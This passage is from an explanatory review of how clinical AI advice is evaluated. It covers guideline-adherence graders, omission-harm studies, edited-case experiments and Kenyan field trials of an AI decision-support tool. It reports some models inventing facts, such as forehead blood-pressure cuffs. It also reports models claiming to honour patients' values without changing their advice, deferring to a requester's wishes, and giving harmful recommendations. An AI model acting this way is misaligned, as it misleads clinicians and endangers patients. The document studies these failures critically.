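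| 3 | Minor deviation | Leaving out routine monitoring, or ordering a test too early |
| 2 | Moderate deviation | Leaving out something important, without immediate risk of severe harm |
| 1 | Major deviation | A treatment that is dangerous for this patient, or a missed emergency |

The reported adherence rate is the share of plans that score 4. The scale accepts suitable alternatives and grades errors by severity, which avoids two weaknesses of ordinary adherence rates. But the grader is also told to judge strictly against the reference answer and not to override it with outside clinical opinions. A plan that omits the main recommended treatment for a good reason the article doesn't mention would probably score 2.

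The scale penalises some kinds of excess, including needless hospital admission and premature surgery, but not others. The grader is instructed not to mark down "safe precautionary empiric antimicrobials", meaning antibiotics given just in case. The instructions describe many more omissions than excesses.

Bergamaschi and colleagues found that the grader and doctors gave the same score to 89% of 200 AI-written plans. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers had adjusted the grader to match these same ratings, and the doctors had seen a score from an earlier version of the grader before giving their own. Most plans were also good, and the grader gave a 4 to 13 of the 42 that doctors scored below 4. Only one plan was a major deviation, so the comparison provides almost no evidence of how well the grader detects dangerous advice.

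### Models follow the guideline in front of them

On the core benchmark, unaided adherence ranged from 71.6% for the weakest of the seven Gemini models to 83.1% for the strongest, Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the researchers gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the relevant extract from the right article, it reached 96.2%. With the whole article it reached only 92.4%, partly because details about other kinds of patient led it to make errors.

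The cases that depend on date or region show what happens when the model has the wrong guidance. The table gives average adherence across the seven models.

| Help given | Recently changed US guidance | Regional cases, US patient | Regional cases, international patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 69.2% | 58.1% |
| Web search | 75.5% | 68.8% | 62.3% |
| Correct guideline | 85.9% | 82.4% | 77.0% |
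| Outdated guideline, or another region's | Worse than no help | Worse than no help | Worse than no help |

When given no guideline, the models often used older advice or American thresholds, even when the case placed the patient in another country. All seven did worse with the wrong guideline than with none. Bergamaschi and colleagues think a model's tendency to follow the guideline it is given can be useful, since a hospital may want it to follow local rules. But the same tendency can lead a model to follow a guideline that doesn't apply to the patient.

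The regional cases are the closest the benchmark comes to detecting unjustified guideline-following. Because the right answer still comes from a different guideline, these cases show whether a model can apply the correct guideline, but not whether it can tell when a patient is an exception to all of them.

### Doctors' scores with and without AI

Nine American primary care doctors also took 200 cases from the test, with one doctor per case. For each case, the doctor wrote a plan using ordinary references but no AI, then saw a plan from Gemini 3 Flash and could revise their own. Adherence rose from 50.5% to 70.0%.

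| Type of case | Cases | Doctor alone | Doctor after seeing the AI plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care clinic | 95 | 61% | 74% |
| Emergency or general hospital care | 52 | 52% | 73% |
| Specialist care | 53 | 30% | 60% |
| All | 200 | 50.5% | 70.0% |

Scores went up in 51 cases and down in 6. Doctors mostly added missing items, such as a test or referral. In 4% of cases they added something inappropriate, and in another 4% they removed something necessary.

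The low starting score is weak evidence about the doctors' ordinary competence, since more than half the cases were outside routine primary care. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who revised their plans without seeing the AI's, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering their plans.

Bergamaschi and colleagues write that models can score higher "through checklist-style completeness", because doctors usually write short notes, start with the most useful steps and leave some tests for a later visit, while a model can list every textbook test without extra effort. They add that the doctors' higher scores after seeing the AI plan may partly reflect more thorough writing rather than better care. They also cite work showing that language models recommend more expensive care than the treating doctors.

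The same plans were also rewritten at more than twice the length to check whether wordiness affects the grader, and 96% kept the same score. But the longer plans recommended the same actions, so the check doesn't show how the grader scores a plan that adds unnecessary tests.

They also call strict adherence to an article about one disease "an imperfect proxy for clinical quality", and cite Boyd's and Tinetti's work on patients with several illnesses.

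The grader gave a 4 to 163 (81.5%) of the AI's own plans for these 200 cases. The doctors could have come close to that score by copying the AI, but they scored 70.0% because they rejected some of its suggestions. In one case, a doctor rightly ignored its advice to start a thyroid hormone before a test had confirmed that the patient needed it. In other cases, doctors probably rejected good advice. As with overridden drug alerts, finding out how often doctors were right to reject the advice would require reviewing the decisions one at a time.

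### When the official answer was wrong for the patient

Kaul and Khurshid describe cases in which official documents led AI to make mistakes. One is based on a published report about an 87-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, heart failure and swollen ankles. She took five drugs and often missed doses, and a scan had just shown that her heart was pumping more weakly. One drug, diltiazem, can cause swelling. She took furosemide, which removes fluid, to treat the swelling, and it had worsened her low potassium. Doctors call the use of one drug to treat another's side effects a prescribing cascade.

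Her doctor replaced diltiazem with another drug, lowered the furosemide and changed a third drug to a once-daily form. Her heart condition and the swelling both improved. Kaul and Khurshid gave the case to OpenEvidence, an AI service for doctors that cites guidelines and research. It recommended raising the furosemide, starting two more kinds of drug and considering a third. This plan, which it described as "guideline-directed", did nothing to simplify her pills. ChatGPT for Clinicians and ChatGPT for Healthcare took account of her missed doses, but neither identified the cascade.

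The case is only partly an example of excessive guideline-following, because OpenEvidence also failed to apply some of the guidance it claimed to follow. Its answer never mentions diltiazem, which can worsen heart failure in a patient whose heart pumps weakly. The standard advice is to stop or taper the drug, and ChatGPT for Clinicians, which also drew on guidelines, recommended this. OpenEvidence misapplied a guideline in a second example too, when it recommended a statin for a 37-year-old man under a 2018 American guideline and ignored a newer blood test that he had already had. Kaul and Khurshid use this second case to show that guidelines go out of date, but they note in passing that the man was three years too young for the recommendation.

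Kaul and Khurshid's other main case concerns how some researchers check test questions. For RxQA, a set of questions about drugs, a language model compares proposed answers with the drug's official label before pharmacists review them. Kaul and Khurshid wrote a question about a real 28-year-old woman who had been hospitalized nine times in a year for pancreatitis. She had one altered copy of the gene involved in cystic fibrosis, and her pancreatitis resolved after she took ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. The label doesn't cover this use. When they proposed "ineffective" as the right answer, Gemini checked the label and approved that answer, although the one they wanted was "effective, with low certainty".

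They then attached the published report of her treatment, and Gemini chose the answer they wanted. When they replaced her with an invented man whose pancreatitis came from heavy drinking, Gemini correctly answered that the drug wouldn't work. This suggests that the model could reason about the individual patient, and that the fault was in treating the label as the full truth.

The question was never part of RxQA, so the experiment shows that the automated check can approve a wrong answer, but not that the benchmark contains wrong answers. The "right" answer also rests mainly on one patient's recovery and a plausible mechanism. Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge that their cases are scientifically uncertain, and say they needed unusual ones in which published evidence contradicts the official document and the model has missed it. Choosing cases where a method failed is a reasonable way to show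 that it can fail, but not how often.

Their survey of the field is stronger evidence of a general problem. They classified 789 published language model evaluations that involved treatment, of which 702 used guidelines or human opinion to determine the right answer. Only 16 were reusable tests of treatment decisions based on what happened to real patients.

### How much harm comes from omissions

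Rubrics may reward long lists because leaving something out is usually the more dangerous mistake. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this. Its benchmark, NOHARM, starts from 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist for advice, and lists possible actions for each case, 4,249 in total. Usually three doctors, mostly specialists, rated each action for that particular patient, including the harm that could come from wrongly taking it or wrongly leaving it out.

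Wu and colleagues found that following a model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions. These results support penalizing important omissions heavily in benchmarks.

Recommending more can make a model's advice safer or less safe, depending on how much it already recommends. In tests of models from 2025, Wu and colleagues measured restraint, roughly the share of a model's recommendations that were clearly useful instead of debatable. The safest models had a middling level. When the researchers prompted GPT-5, which was fairly restrained, to recommend more, its advice became safer. The same change made advice from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended a great deal, less safe. A rubric that only rewards inclusions would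 not detect that loss of safety.

Under NOHARM, the 79-year-old woman's doctor could get credit for leaving her treatment alone, because reviewers judge whether each action suits the particular patient instead of looking up a recommendation. This makes its physician study easier to interpret than Google's. Wu and colleagues randomly varied whether 101 American doctors could use AI on each of six cases. The doctors did better with AI but still scored below many AI systems working alone, and they often left out AI suggestions that the reviewers had rated as appropriate for that patient. Those omissions are less likely to reflect good judgment than they would be if the standard were an article about a single disease.

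The emphasis on omissions partly reflects the choice of cases. Doctors write to specialists when they think a patient may need something more, so doing nothing is riskier for these patients than for people at a routine visit. The reviewers also considered only medical harm to the patient and ignored cost, so a needless blood test would count for little.

They also rated most actions separately, which can hide harm from combining them. Boyd's hypothetical woman with five diseases would take 12 drugs if her doctor followed every guideline. Reviewers who considered each drug separately might approve all 12, and a model that recommended the whole list would then score well.

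## Experiments that change the question or the patient

A benchmark score shows how often a model reaches the expected answer, but not which details of the case it used. The model may have used the patient's details, or it may have relied on a few words familiar from many similar questions in its training data. Researchers can learn more by changing one thing and asking again. They have changed the answer options, the evidence, the patient's circumstances and wishes, and details that should not affect the answer.

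### Taking away the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, an exam-style benchmark, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the changed questions, and the test used the 68 for which the new option was clearly correct. The researchers reasoned that if a model works out what the patient needs, it should find that none of the remaining options provides it.

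All six models did worse on the changed questions. The table shows three of them.

| Model | Original questions | Right answer replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 43% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the only reasoning models in the group, lost the least. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. With 68 questions the estimates are rough, and DeepSeek-R1's true drop could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 percentage points.

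Bedi and colleagues took the drop as a sign of pattern matching, since each question still called for the same clinical reasoning. But the task had changed, because a model can answer the original version by choosing the option that looks best, even if it isn't sure, while the new version requires it to be confident that every other option is wrong. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) offers choosing the best-looking option as a general explanation of how models answer multiple-choice questions. A model that works this way would do badly on the changed questions even if it had never seen the originals.

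Work outside medicine also suggests that the format accounts for part of the drop. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), accuracy fell from 63% to 28.5% when "none of the above" became the right answer, but rose to 58% after a model was trained for the task. Such training probably helps more by teaching a model to consider the option than by teaching it new facts.

No doctors took Bedi's changed test, so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen. Testing people this way is difficult because the new option, "none of the other answers", is always right, and anyone who notices can get full marks without reading the cases. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (2024) made the same substitution and, for this reason, gave the changed exam only to models. Mixing in questions where the new option is wrong would solve the problem.

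Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help models recognise that none of the options is right. *Medmarks* found that letting OpenAI's gpt-oss models reason for longer raised their scores on nearly all of its benchmarks, but a set of questions testing this ability was one of the two exceptions.

### Questions where habit gives the wrong answer

Psychologists call it the Einstellung effect when a familiar problem triggers a habitual solution and hides a better one. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek et al., 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions written to provoke this effect in language models. Some questions combine a familiar cue with a fact that rules out the usual conclusion. In one, the patient takes a blood thinner, which normally raises concern about bleeding in the brain, but the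 case also states that the patient has no brain. Other questions put a test result at or just past a familiar cut-off, then add context that makes the cut-off inapplicable. About half of all the questions offer the option of seeking more information, which is the right choice when the case doesn't yet justify acting.

The cut-off questions come closest to testing justified deviation, because the right answer depends on noticing that the usual rule doesn't fit this patient.

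The questions were meant to require no specialist knowledge, and Kim and colleagues kept only those that at least two of three physicians thought reasonable for a new medical graduate. Five doctors who took the test averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. In a question about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1 recommended rechecking the pressure, which is usually sensible, and falsely claimed that there are special cuffs for measuring it on the forehead.

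These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do much better. In a follow-up study, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2026) found that strong reasoning models avoided the traps more often than weaker ones and matched the doctors' performance. On the questions that doctors most often missed, the top five models answered 55% to 70% correctly. The average of 37% that *Medmarks* reports on the same test doesn't contradict the follow-up, because it covers 61 models, many of them small.

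Models and doctors also seem to have trouble with different questions. In the original study, most of the doctors got 20 of the 100 questions wrong. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on those 20, almost the same as its score on the whole test. If the model had found the same questions hard, it should have scored lower on them.

Every question in mARC-QA contains a trap, so it measures roughly how often a model catches exceptions, but not how often the model departs from the usual answer when that answer is correct. A model that rejected every familiar pattern could score well on it but perform badly in a clinic.

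### New questions of the ordinary kind

If models mainly remembered exam questions, they should do badly on new ones. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) had six leading models from late 2025 write 300 difficult exam questions. A search found no exact or near copies in the main public question sets. The six models then scored between 86% and 92% on the new questions. On a sample of 90, doctors scored 86%, while at least three of the six models were right on 94% of the questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

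Leading models can therefore answer exam questions they haven't seen. But language models wrote and vetted these questions, so the new cases may repeat the patterns of the old ones in different words. The result is stronger evidence that the models don't depend on memorised answers than that they don't depend on familiar patterns.

Results from Mercor, a company that supplies training and test data to AI developers, are less reassuring. Mercor extended MedXpertQA, a hard public benchmark, with 200 new questions that combine text and medical images. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.5% on the public questions and 64.7% on the new ones. Opus 5 fell from 79.8% to 64.1%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 83.5% to 62.7%. The new questions may be harder, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the models' familiarity with the public set.

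### Changing the evidence

A more direct test keeps the question the same and changes the patient's findings. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. They started from a large set of synthetic patients and picked those with two almost equally likely diagnoses. A language model wrote each patient's story in the first person. It then replaced the findings that pointed to the first diagnosis with findings that pointed to the second and kept everything else the same, so a model that uses the evidence should change its answer.

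The table shows results for three well-known models from 2025. The last column shows how often a model repeated the old diagnosis in pairs where it had gotten the original right.

| Model | Original right | Both versions right | Stuck to the old diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 16% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 11% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 12% | 43% |

GPT-5 diagnosed the original case correctly in 54 of 100 pairs. In the changed versions of those 54 cases, it gave the new diagnosis in 16, repeated the old one in 28 and gave another wrong answer in 10. The models repeated the old diagnosis especially often when the new one was a disease that can look like something more common, such as a blood clot in the lung.

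Chen and colleagues concluded that stronger models are more prone to this error because they have learned the usual patterns too well, but their figures only weakly support this. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, stuck to the old diagnosis in just 37% of eligible pairs, partly because it often switched to another wrong answer. It got both versions right in only 3% of all pairs. GPT-5 got both versions right more often than any other unaided model.

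The test also makes models look worse than they would in a clinic. The researchers chose patients with two nearly tied diagnoses, so the cases are hard in either version, which helps explain why no unaided model got much more than half of the originals right. Four doctors reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96% of them, so faulty cases probably don't explain the result. But the cases are synthetic, and a real doctor would usually order a test before choosing between two equally likely diagnoses.

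### How much a finding should count

A new finding usually makes a diagnosis or plan somewhat more or less likely to be right, and seldom reverses it. Medical educators measure this kind of judgment with script concordance tests. Each question describes a patient, names a diagnosis or plan the doctor is considering, and adds a new finding. The test-taker then rates the finding's effect on that diagnosis or plan from −2 (much less likely or appropriate) to +2 (much more), with 0 for no change.

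A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions, which have no single correct answer. The panel's most popular response to a question earns one point, and any other response earns the number of panelists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular one.

Suppose a doctor is thinking of stepping up treatment for the 79-year-old woman with an HbA1c of 8.6%. The doctor then learns that she has twice felt shaky before lunch this month, a possible sign of low blood sugar. Ten hypothetical panelists answer as follows.

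| Stepping up treatment becomes | Panelists | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Much less appropriate (−2) | 3 | 0.6 |
| Somewhat less appropriate (−1) | 5 | 1.0 |
| No different (0) | 2 | 0.4 |
| Somewhat more appropriate (+1) | 0 | 0 |
| Much more appropriate (+2) | 0 | 0 |

A model that overreacts to the shakiness loses 0.4 points, and one that ignores it loses 0.6. Because some findings shouldn't change anything, a test can also detect a model that treats every new detail as important, which most other medical benchmarks don't measure.

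The score still measures agreement with a panel, and the panel may be wrong. If five panelists choose −2 and the other five choose +1, both responses earn full credit, although they can't both be good advice. Panelists may also avoid the ends of the scale out of caution. A test-taker who never answers −2 or +2 would then gain points without understanding the patients any better.

McCoy and colleagues published 750 script concordance questions for language models in 2025. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, summarises their result as models doing worse than senior clinicians at reasoning under uncertainty. The models they tested are now old, but the questions are public and *Medmarks* includes them, so researchers can give them to newer models.

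Models also seem to reason less well from partial evidence than from a complete case. Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, described a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues in which models usually named the right final diagnosis once they had all the data, but struggled early in the case. A doctor deciding whether to depart from a guideline is often at that early stage, and may not yet know which facts about the patient matter.

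### Changing a fact that the guideline covers

The tests so far mostly concern diagnosis. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a paired-case test, which checks whether a model changes its recommended action when a relevant fact changes and keeps it when an irrelevant fact changes.

MedGuideX is a small model that Shen and colleagues trained to apply guidelines. They used a language model to turn guideline recommendations into 2,793 short computer programs, each of which takes facts about a patient and returns the recommended action. They then ran the programs on invented patients, changed one fact and ran them again. This produced thousands of training questions about how the recommended action depends on the patient's condition.

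Shen and colleagues tested MedGuideX on guidelines it hadn't seen in training. A stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote 100 cases and two edited versions of each. One edit changed a fact that should alter the action, and the other changed a fact that should not. The tested models received the guideline passage with the case and answered each version separately. The comparison models were MedGuideX's base model, Qwen3.5-9B, and a "Direct QA" version trained on the same questions but with answers that a language model had written straight from the guideline text.

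| Model | Original right | Both right, action should stay | Both right, action should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66 | 47 | 35 |
| Direct QA | 72 | 52 | 41 |
| MedGuideX | 74 | 59 | 51 |

MedGuideX correctly handled 51 of the 100 pairs in which the action should change, compared with 41 for Direct QA. With so few pairs, some of that gap could be due to chance. MedGuideX also did better on the pairs in which the action should stay the same, so it had not simply learned to change its answer whenever a case changed.

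The middle column shows why a test needs both kinds of edit. Of the 74 original cases that MedGuideX got right, it got 15 (20%) wrong after an edit that should have made no difference and 23 (31%) wrong after an edit that should have changed the action. Many of the 23 failures may therefore reflect general unreliability rather than a tendency to stick to the first plan. A test with only the second kind of edit would have counted all of them as rigidity.

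Clinical AI can also choose the right action for the wrong reason. Two language models checked whether MedGuideX's written explanations identified the decisive facts and applied the correct rule. One accepted about 59% of the explanations and the other about 60%, although 68% of the actions were right.

These results come from models far smaller than the leading ones, and GPT-6.1 Sol supplied both the cases and the answer key. A medical expert agreed with 47 of 50 of its verdicts on the explanations, but that review didn't cover the answer key. The training programs also had faults. One, based on a guideline about collecting urine from children, gave an exception the wrong priority, so it could recommend both a catheter and an ordinary clean sample. The guideline called for a catheter only when a reliable clean sample was unavailable. When Shen and colleagues corrected the priority, the stored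 answers changed in four of the six edited training cases based on that rule. They checked this rule specifically, so the example doesn't show how common such faults are, but automated processes can easily get exceptions wrong.

The right action always comes from the guideline, as in the Google benchmark built from BMJ Best Practice, so the test can't measure whether a model would recognise a patient whom the guideline doesn't fit.

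### Changing what the patient wants

Sanjay Basu, an American physician, tested whether models respond to patients' stated preferences. The test used two cases based on notes from the care of people on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was on chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

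Basu gave each case to four models in 13 versions. One version stated no preference. The other 12 each added a statement from the patient, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". Together, the statements covered both sides of six issues, including risk, cost and the burden of treatment. Each model recommended a plan and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5. For eight of the 12 statements, Basu decided in advance which way the rating should move.

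| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change in rating | Moved as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 62.5% |

All four models reported that they had acknowledged the patient's values every time the patient stated any. They could therefore all get full marks on a rubric criterion such as "acknowledges the patient's preferences", even though they differed in how often their advice shifted in the right direction. Basu calls this a gap between what models acknowledge and what they recommend.

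The gap is real in these data, but it may not mean that the models ignored their patients. Claude and Gemini started at 2.0, so a patient who wanted gentler care could lower either model's rating by one point at most. If the first plan already suited that patient, keeping it was reasonable but would not count as a move in the expected direction.

Medical facts can also limit how far a preference should change the plan. GPT-5.2 moved as expected for only four of the eight statements in the heart case, which implies that it did so for all eight in the cancer case. Chest discomfort may need urgent tests whether or not the patient is comfortable with risk. A doctor might explain the tests differently to a cautious patient and a bold one, but still order the same tests for both.

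The percentages are very rough because they come from two cases and one run of each version. Each model had only 16 chances to move in the expected direction, so the difference between 62.5% and 75% is two answers. The models also rated their own plans, and no clinician checked whether a plan with a lower rating was gentler.

Basu tried several ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive in the heart case. When the model listed the patient's values before recommending anything, its ratings moved slightly less than before. Having it score each treatment against several criteria raised the number of expected moves from four out of eight to five. This change is too small to show that the method works, but the method is plausible because scoring the options forces the model to use the preference instead of just mentioning it.

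### Changes that should not matter

Spelling mistakes, a blunt or anxious tone, and the order of the answer options should not normally change a treatment plan. If they do, the model is responding to something other than the patient's needs.

The order of the answer options affects even leading models' scores. *Medmarks* reports that when researchers shuffled the options in mARC-QA, the gap between Grok 4's best and worst scores was 11 percentage points, compared with two when they repeated the test in the same order. The gap was five points with shuffling and three without for GPT-5.1, and five and two for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding one more wrong option to another set of questions, together with shuffling, also lowered scores, most of all for small models.

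Misleading remarks reduce accuracy more. Schmidgall and colleagues worded exam questions to trigger common human biases, and Basu reports that this reduced models' diagnostic accuracy by 10% to 26%.

The effects of demographic labels are harder to interpret. Basu reports that Omar and colleagues collected 1.7 million answers from language models and found systematically different recommendations for patients with certain racial, housing or sexual-orientation labels. These differences are bias if the labels were irrelevant to the decisions, but a label is sometimes relevant. A homeless patient may have nowhere to keep insulin cold, so choosing a different treatment could be tailoring. If the same patient comes in with crushing chest pain, however, he needs the same heart tests as anyone else.

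Tone and spelling can also occasionally matter. A frightened patient may need more explanation, and garbled sentences from someone who normally writes clearly could be a sign of a stroke. Researchers who add typing errors to a case therefore have to make sure the errors don't look like symptoms.

A difference between a model's answers to two versions of a case also does not show which answer is wrong. If a model orders fewer scans for patients with a certain label, it may be ordering too few for them or too many for everyone else. To find out, researchers need a reference standard for each version of the case.

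### Telling tailoring from bias and compliance

A model may change its advice because a fact makes another plan better (tailoring), because of a label that has no bearing on the decision (bias), or to give whatever answer the user seems to want (compliance). One edited case often isn't enough to tell which reason applies. Suppose a doctor tells a model about the 79-year-old woman's two falls from low blood sugar and adds that he would rather leave her treatment alone. If the model agrees, its answer may reflect the danger of another fall or only the doctor's preference.

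Researchers can tell the explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. The table shows what three imaginary models would recommend for the woman. Each model responds to only one kind of change.

| What the researcher adds to the case | Model that tailors | Model biased by the label | Model that complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Step up | Step up | Step up |
| Two falls from low blood sugar | Leave alone | Step up | Step up |
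| A label with no bearing on her treatment | Step up | Leave alone | Step up |
| The doctor's wish to leave treatment alone, with no reason | Step up | Step up | Leave alone |

Real models will often respond to both the patient's history and the doctor's wishes. A model might leave treatment unchanged after hearing about the falls, but do so more often when the doctor also wants it to. Testing the two influences separately and together would show how much each contributes. Researchers also have to run each version several times, because a model may give different answers to the same case.

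Models can comply with documents as well as with people. Some models in the Google study did worse when given another region's guideline, possibly because they followed it without checking whether it applied to the patient.

Complying with a request is hardest to distinguish from tailoring care when the request comes from the patient, because a patient's wishes are a legitimate reason to change the plan. It helps to separate what patients value from what they believe about a treatment. A wish to avoid daily nausea can change which plan is best, but a mistaken belief that only antibiotics will cure a mild eye infection doesn't make antibiotics more effective.

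Stating opposite preferences, as Basu did, also helps. If a model responds to what patients want, its recommendations should move in opposite directions for a patient who fears risk and one who accepts it, at least when the medical facts allow both plans. If it merely becomes more cautious whenever a patient expresses a view, its recommendations will move the same way for both. A model that obeys every request would still pass, so the test also needs cases in which the patient asks for something that would not achieve what the patient wants.

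## Field trials that measure both the written plan and the patient

Experiments on edited cases test a model's advice, but advice helps patients only if it is right for them and a clinician acts on it. Doctors in Google's study followed guidelines more closely after seeing an AI plan, but because the study used written cases, it couldn't show whether real patients would have done better. Researchers have also tested AI in working clinics in Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. In each place, experts rated the written plans, and researchers collected evidence from the patients, such as their recovery or blood test results.

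### The Kenyan clinics before the trial

Penda Health is a chain of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first tried to improve care with fixed rules, building reminders about common conditions into its electronic records in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, the reminders and other efforts to improve quality raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Officers still had significant trouble taking histories, making diagnoses and managing patients, because the rules covered only a narrow range of situations.

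In February 2024, Penda added a language-model tool called AI Consult. In the first version, officers pressed a button to get comments on their notes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The tool's advice on managing the patient matched local guidelines in 1,455 records, or 99%. But the reviewers also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records, so at least 101 contained both guideline-consistent management advice and a harmful recommendation.

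Invented or garbled information, such as a misread abbreviation, can't explain all of these, because the reviewers found it in only 50 encounters. Sometimes the harmful recommendation and the advice that matched the guideline may have concerned different parts of the plan. Still, the figures show that a system can score almost perfectly on agreement with guidelines and also give a fair amount of dangerous advice.

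The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background. Each time an officer finishes an entry, such as the diagnosis or the drugs, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow means advice that the officer can choose to read, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before going on. The model's instructions include a summary of relevant guidelines and facts about Penda's clinics.

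Korom and colleagues, a team from Penda and OpenAI, compared officers who had this version with officers who didn't, across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The AI group avoided about one treatment error for every 14 visits. When GPT-4.1 rated the records instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%. Its ratings may have been too favorable because the notes were shaped by GPT-4o, a model from the same family.

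The patients reported a much smaller difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a trial of the tool at the same clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have access to the tool and 51 to work without it. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients and included 9,347 of them in the main analysis.

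Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned the patient 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which reported events counted as treatment failures.

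The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits and preferred those from the AI group. The odds of a higher rating for the treatment plan were 71% greater with AI (adjusted odds ratio 1.71, 95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). Ratings of the diagnosis and the completeness of the notes improved by similar amounts.

The table shows what happened to decisions that the researchers could count, and to the patients.

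| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct antibiotic decision for patients with fever | 42% | 46% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Treatment started for newly found high blood pressure | 17.4% | 23.5% | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in young children assessed for it | 38% | 36% | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
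| Death or hospital admission | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The groups in the first three rows were small, so the trial could have missed a useful improvement in any of them. But it is odd that the panel rated the plans as clearly better when none of these specific decisions visibly improved.

Part of the reason may be that officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes. A note that includes the model's wording may look more thorough to a reviewer even if the patient leaves with the same drugs. The panel didn't know which notes came from the AI group, but it could still have preferred the model's wording.

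### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

Treatment failed slightly more often with AI (102 patients) than without it (94), but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 suggests that AI reduced the odds of failure by 23%. The adjustment accounts for differences in failure rates between clinics and between officers that exist with or without AI.

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the most likely cause is that the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the AI patients and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic saw 2% of the AI patients and 13% of the others. If failures were more common at clinics that saw a larger share of the AI patients than of the others, the raw figures would make AI look worse than it was.

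An example with two invented clinics shows how this works. AI reduces failures by a quarter at both.

| Clinic | Patients with AI | Failures with AI | Patients without AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 3,000 | 90 (3.0%) | 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) |
| Healthier patients | 1,000 | 9 (0.9%) | 3,000 | 36 (1.2%) |
| Both | 4,000 | 99 (2.5%) | 4,000 | 76 (1.9%) |

The bottom row makes AI look harmful only because three quarters of the AI patients attended the clinic that had sicker patients. The same kind of distortion makes patients treated off guideline look worse in cancer registries. Randomisation usually prevents it, but the researchers randomised only 103 officers, and groups that small can easily be unbalanced. Differences between officers could add to the effect, since a few busy officers with many failures count for more in the raw figures than in the adjusted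 ones.

The adjusted result is the better guide, because differences between clinics are not evidence about the tool. The estimated effect also favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this adds less support than it seems to, because the estimation method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The adjusted result is still compatible with no effect.

### What 196 failures can show

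The interval around the adjusted result runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could plausibly range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore makes a large harm or a very large benefit unlikely, but its results are consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a smaller drop, from 2% to 1.5%, would require well over 30,000 patients by the usual formula. Only 31 patients in the main analysis died or went to hospital, and the researchers estimate that detecting a modest effect on those outcomes would require more than 100,000 patients.

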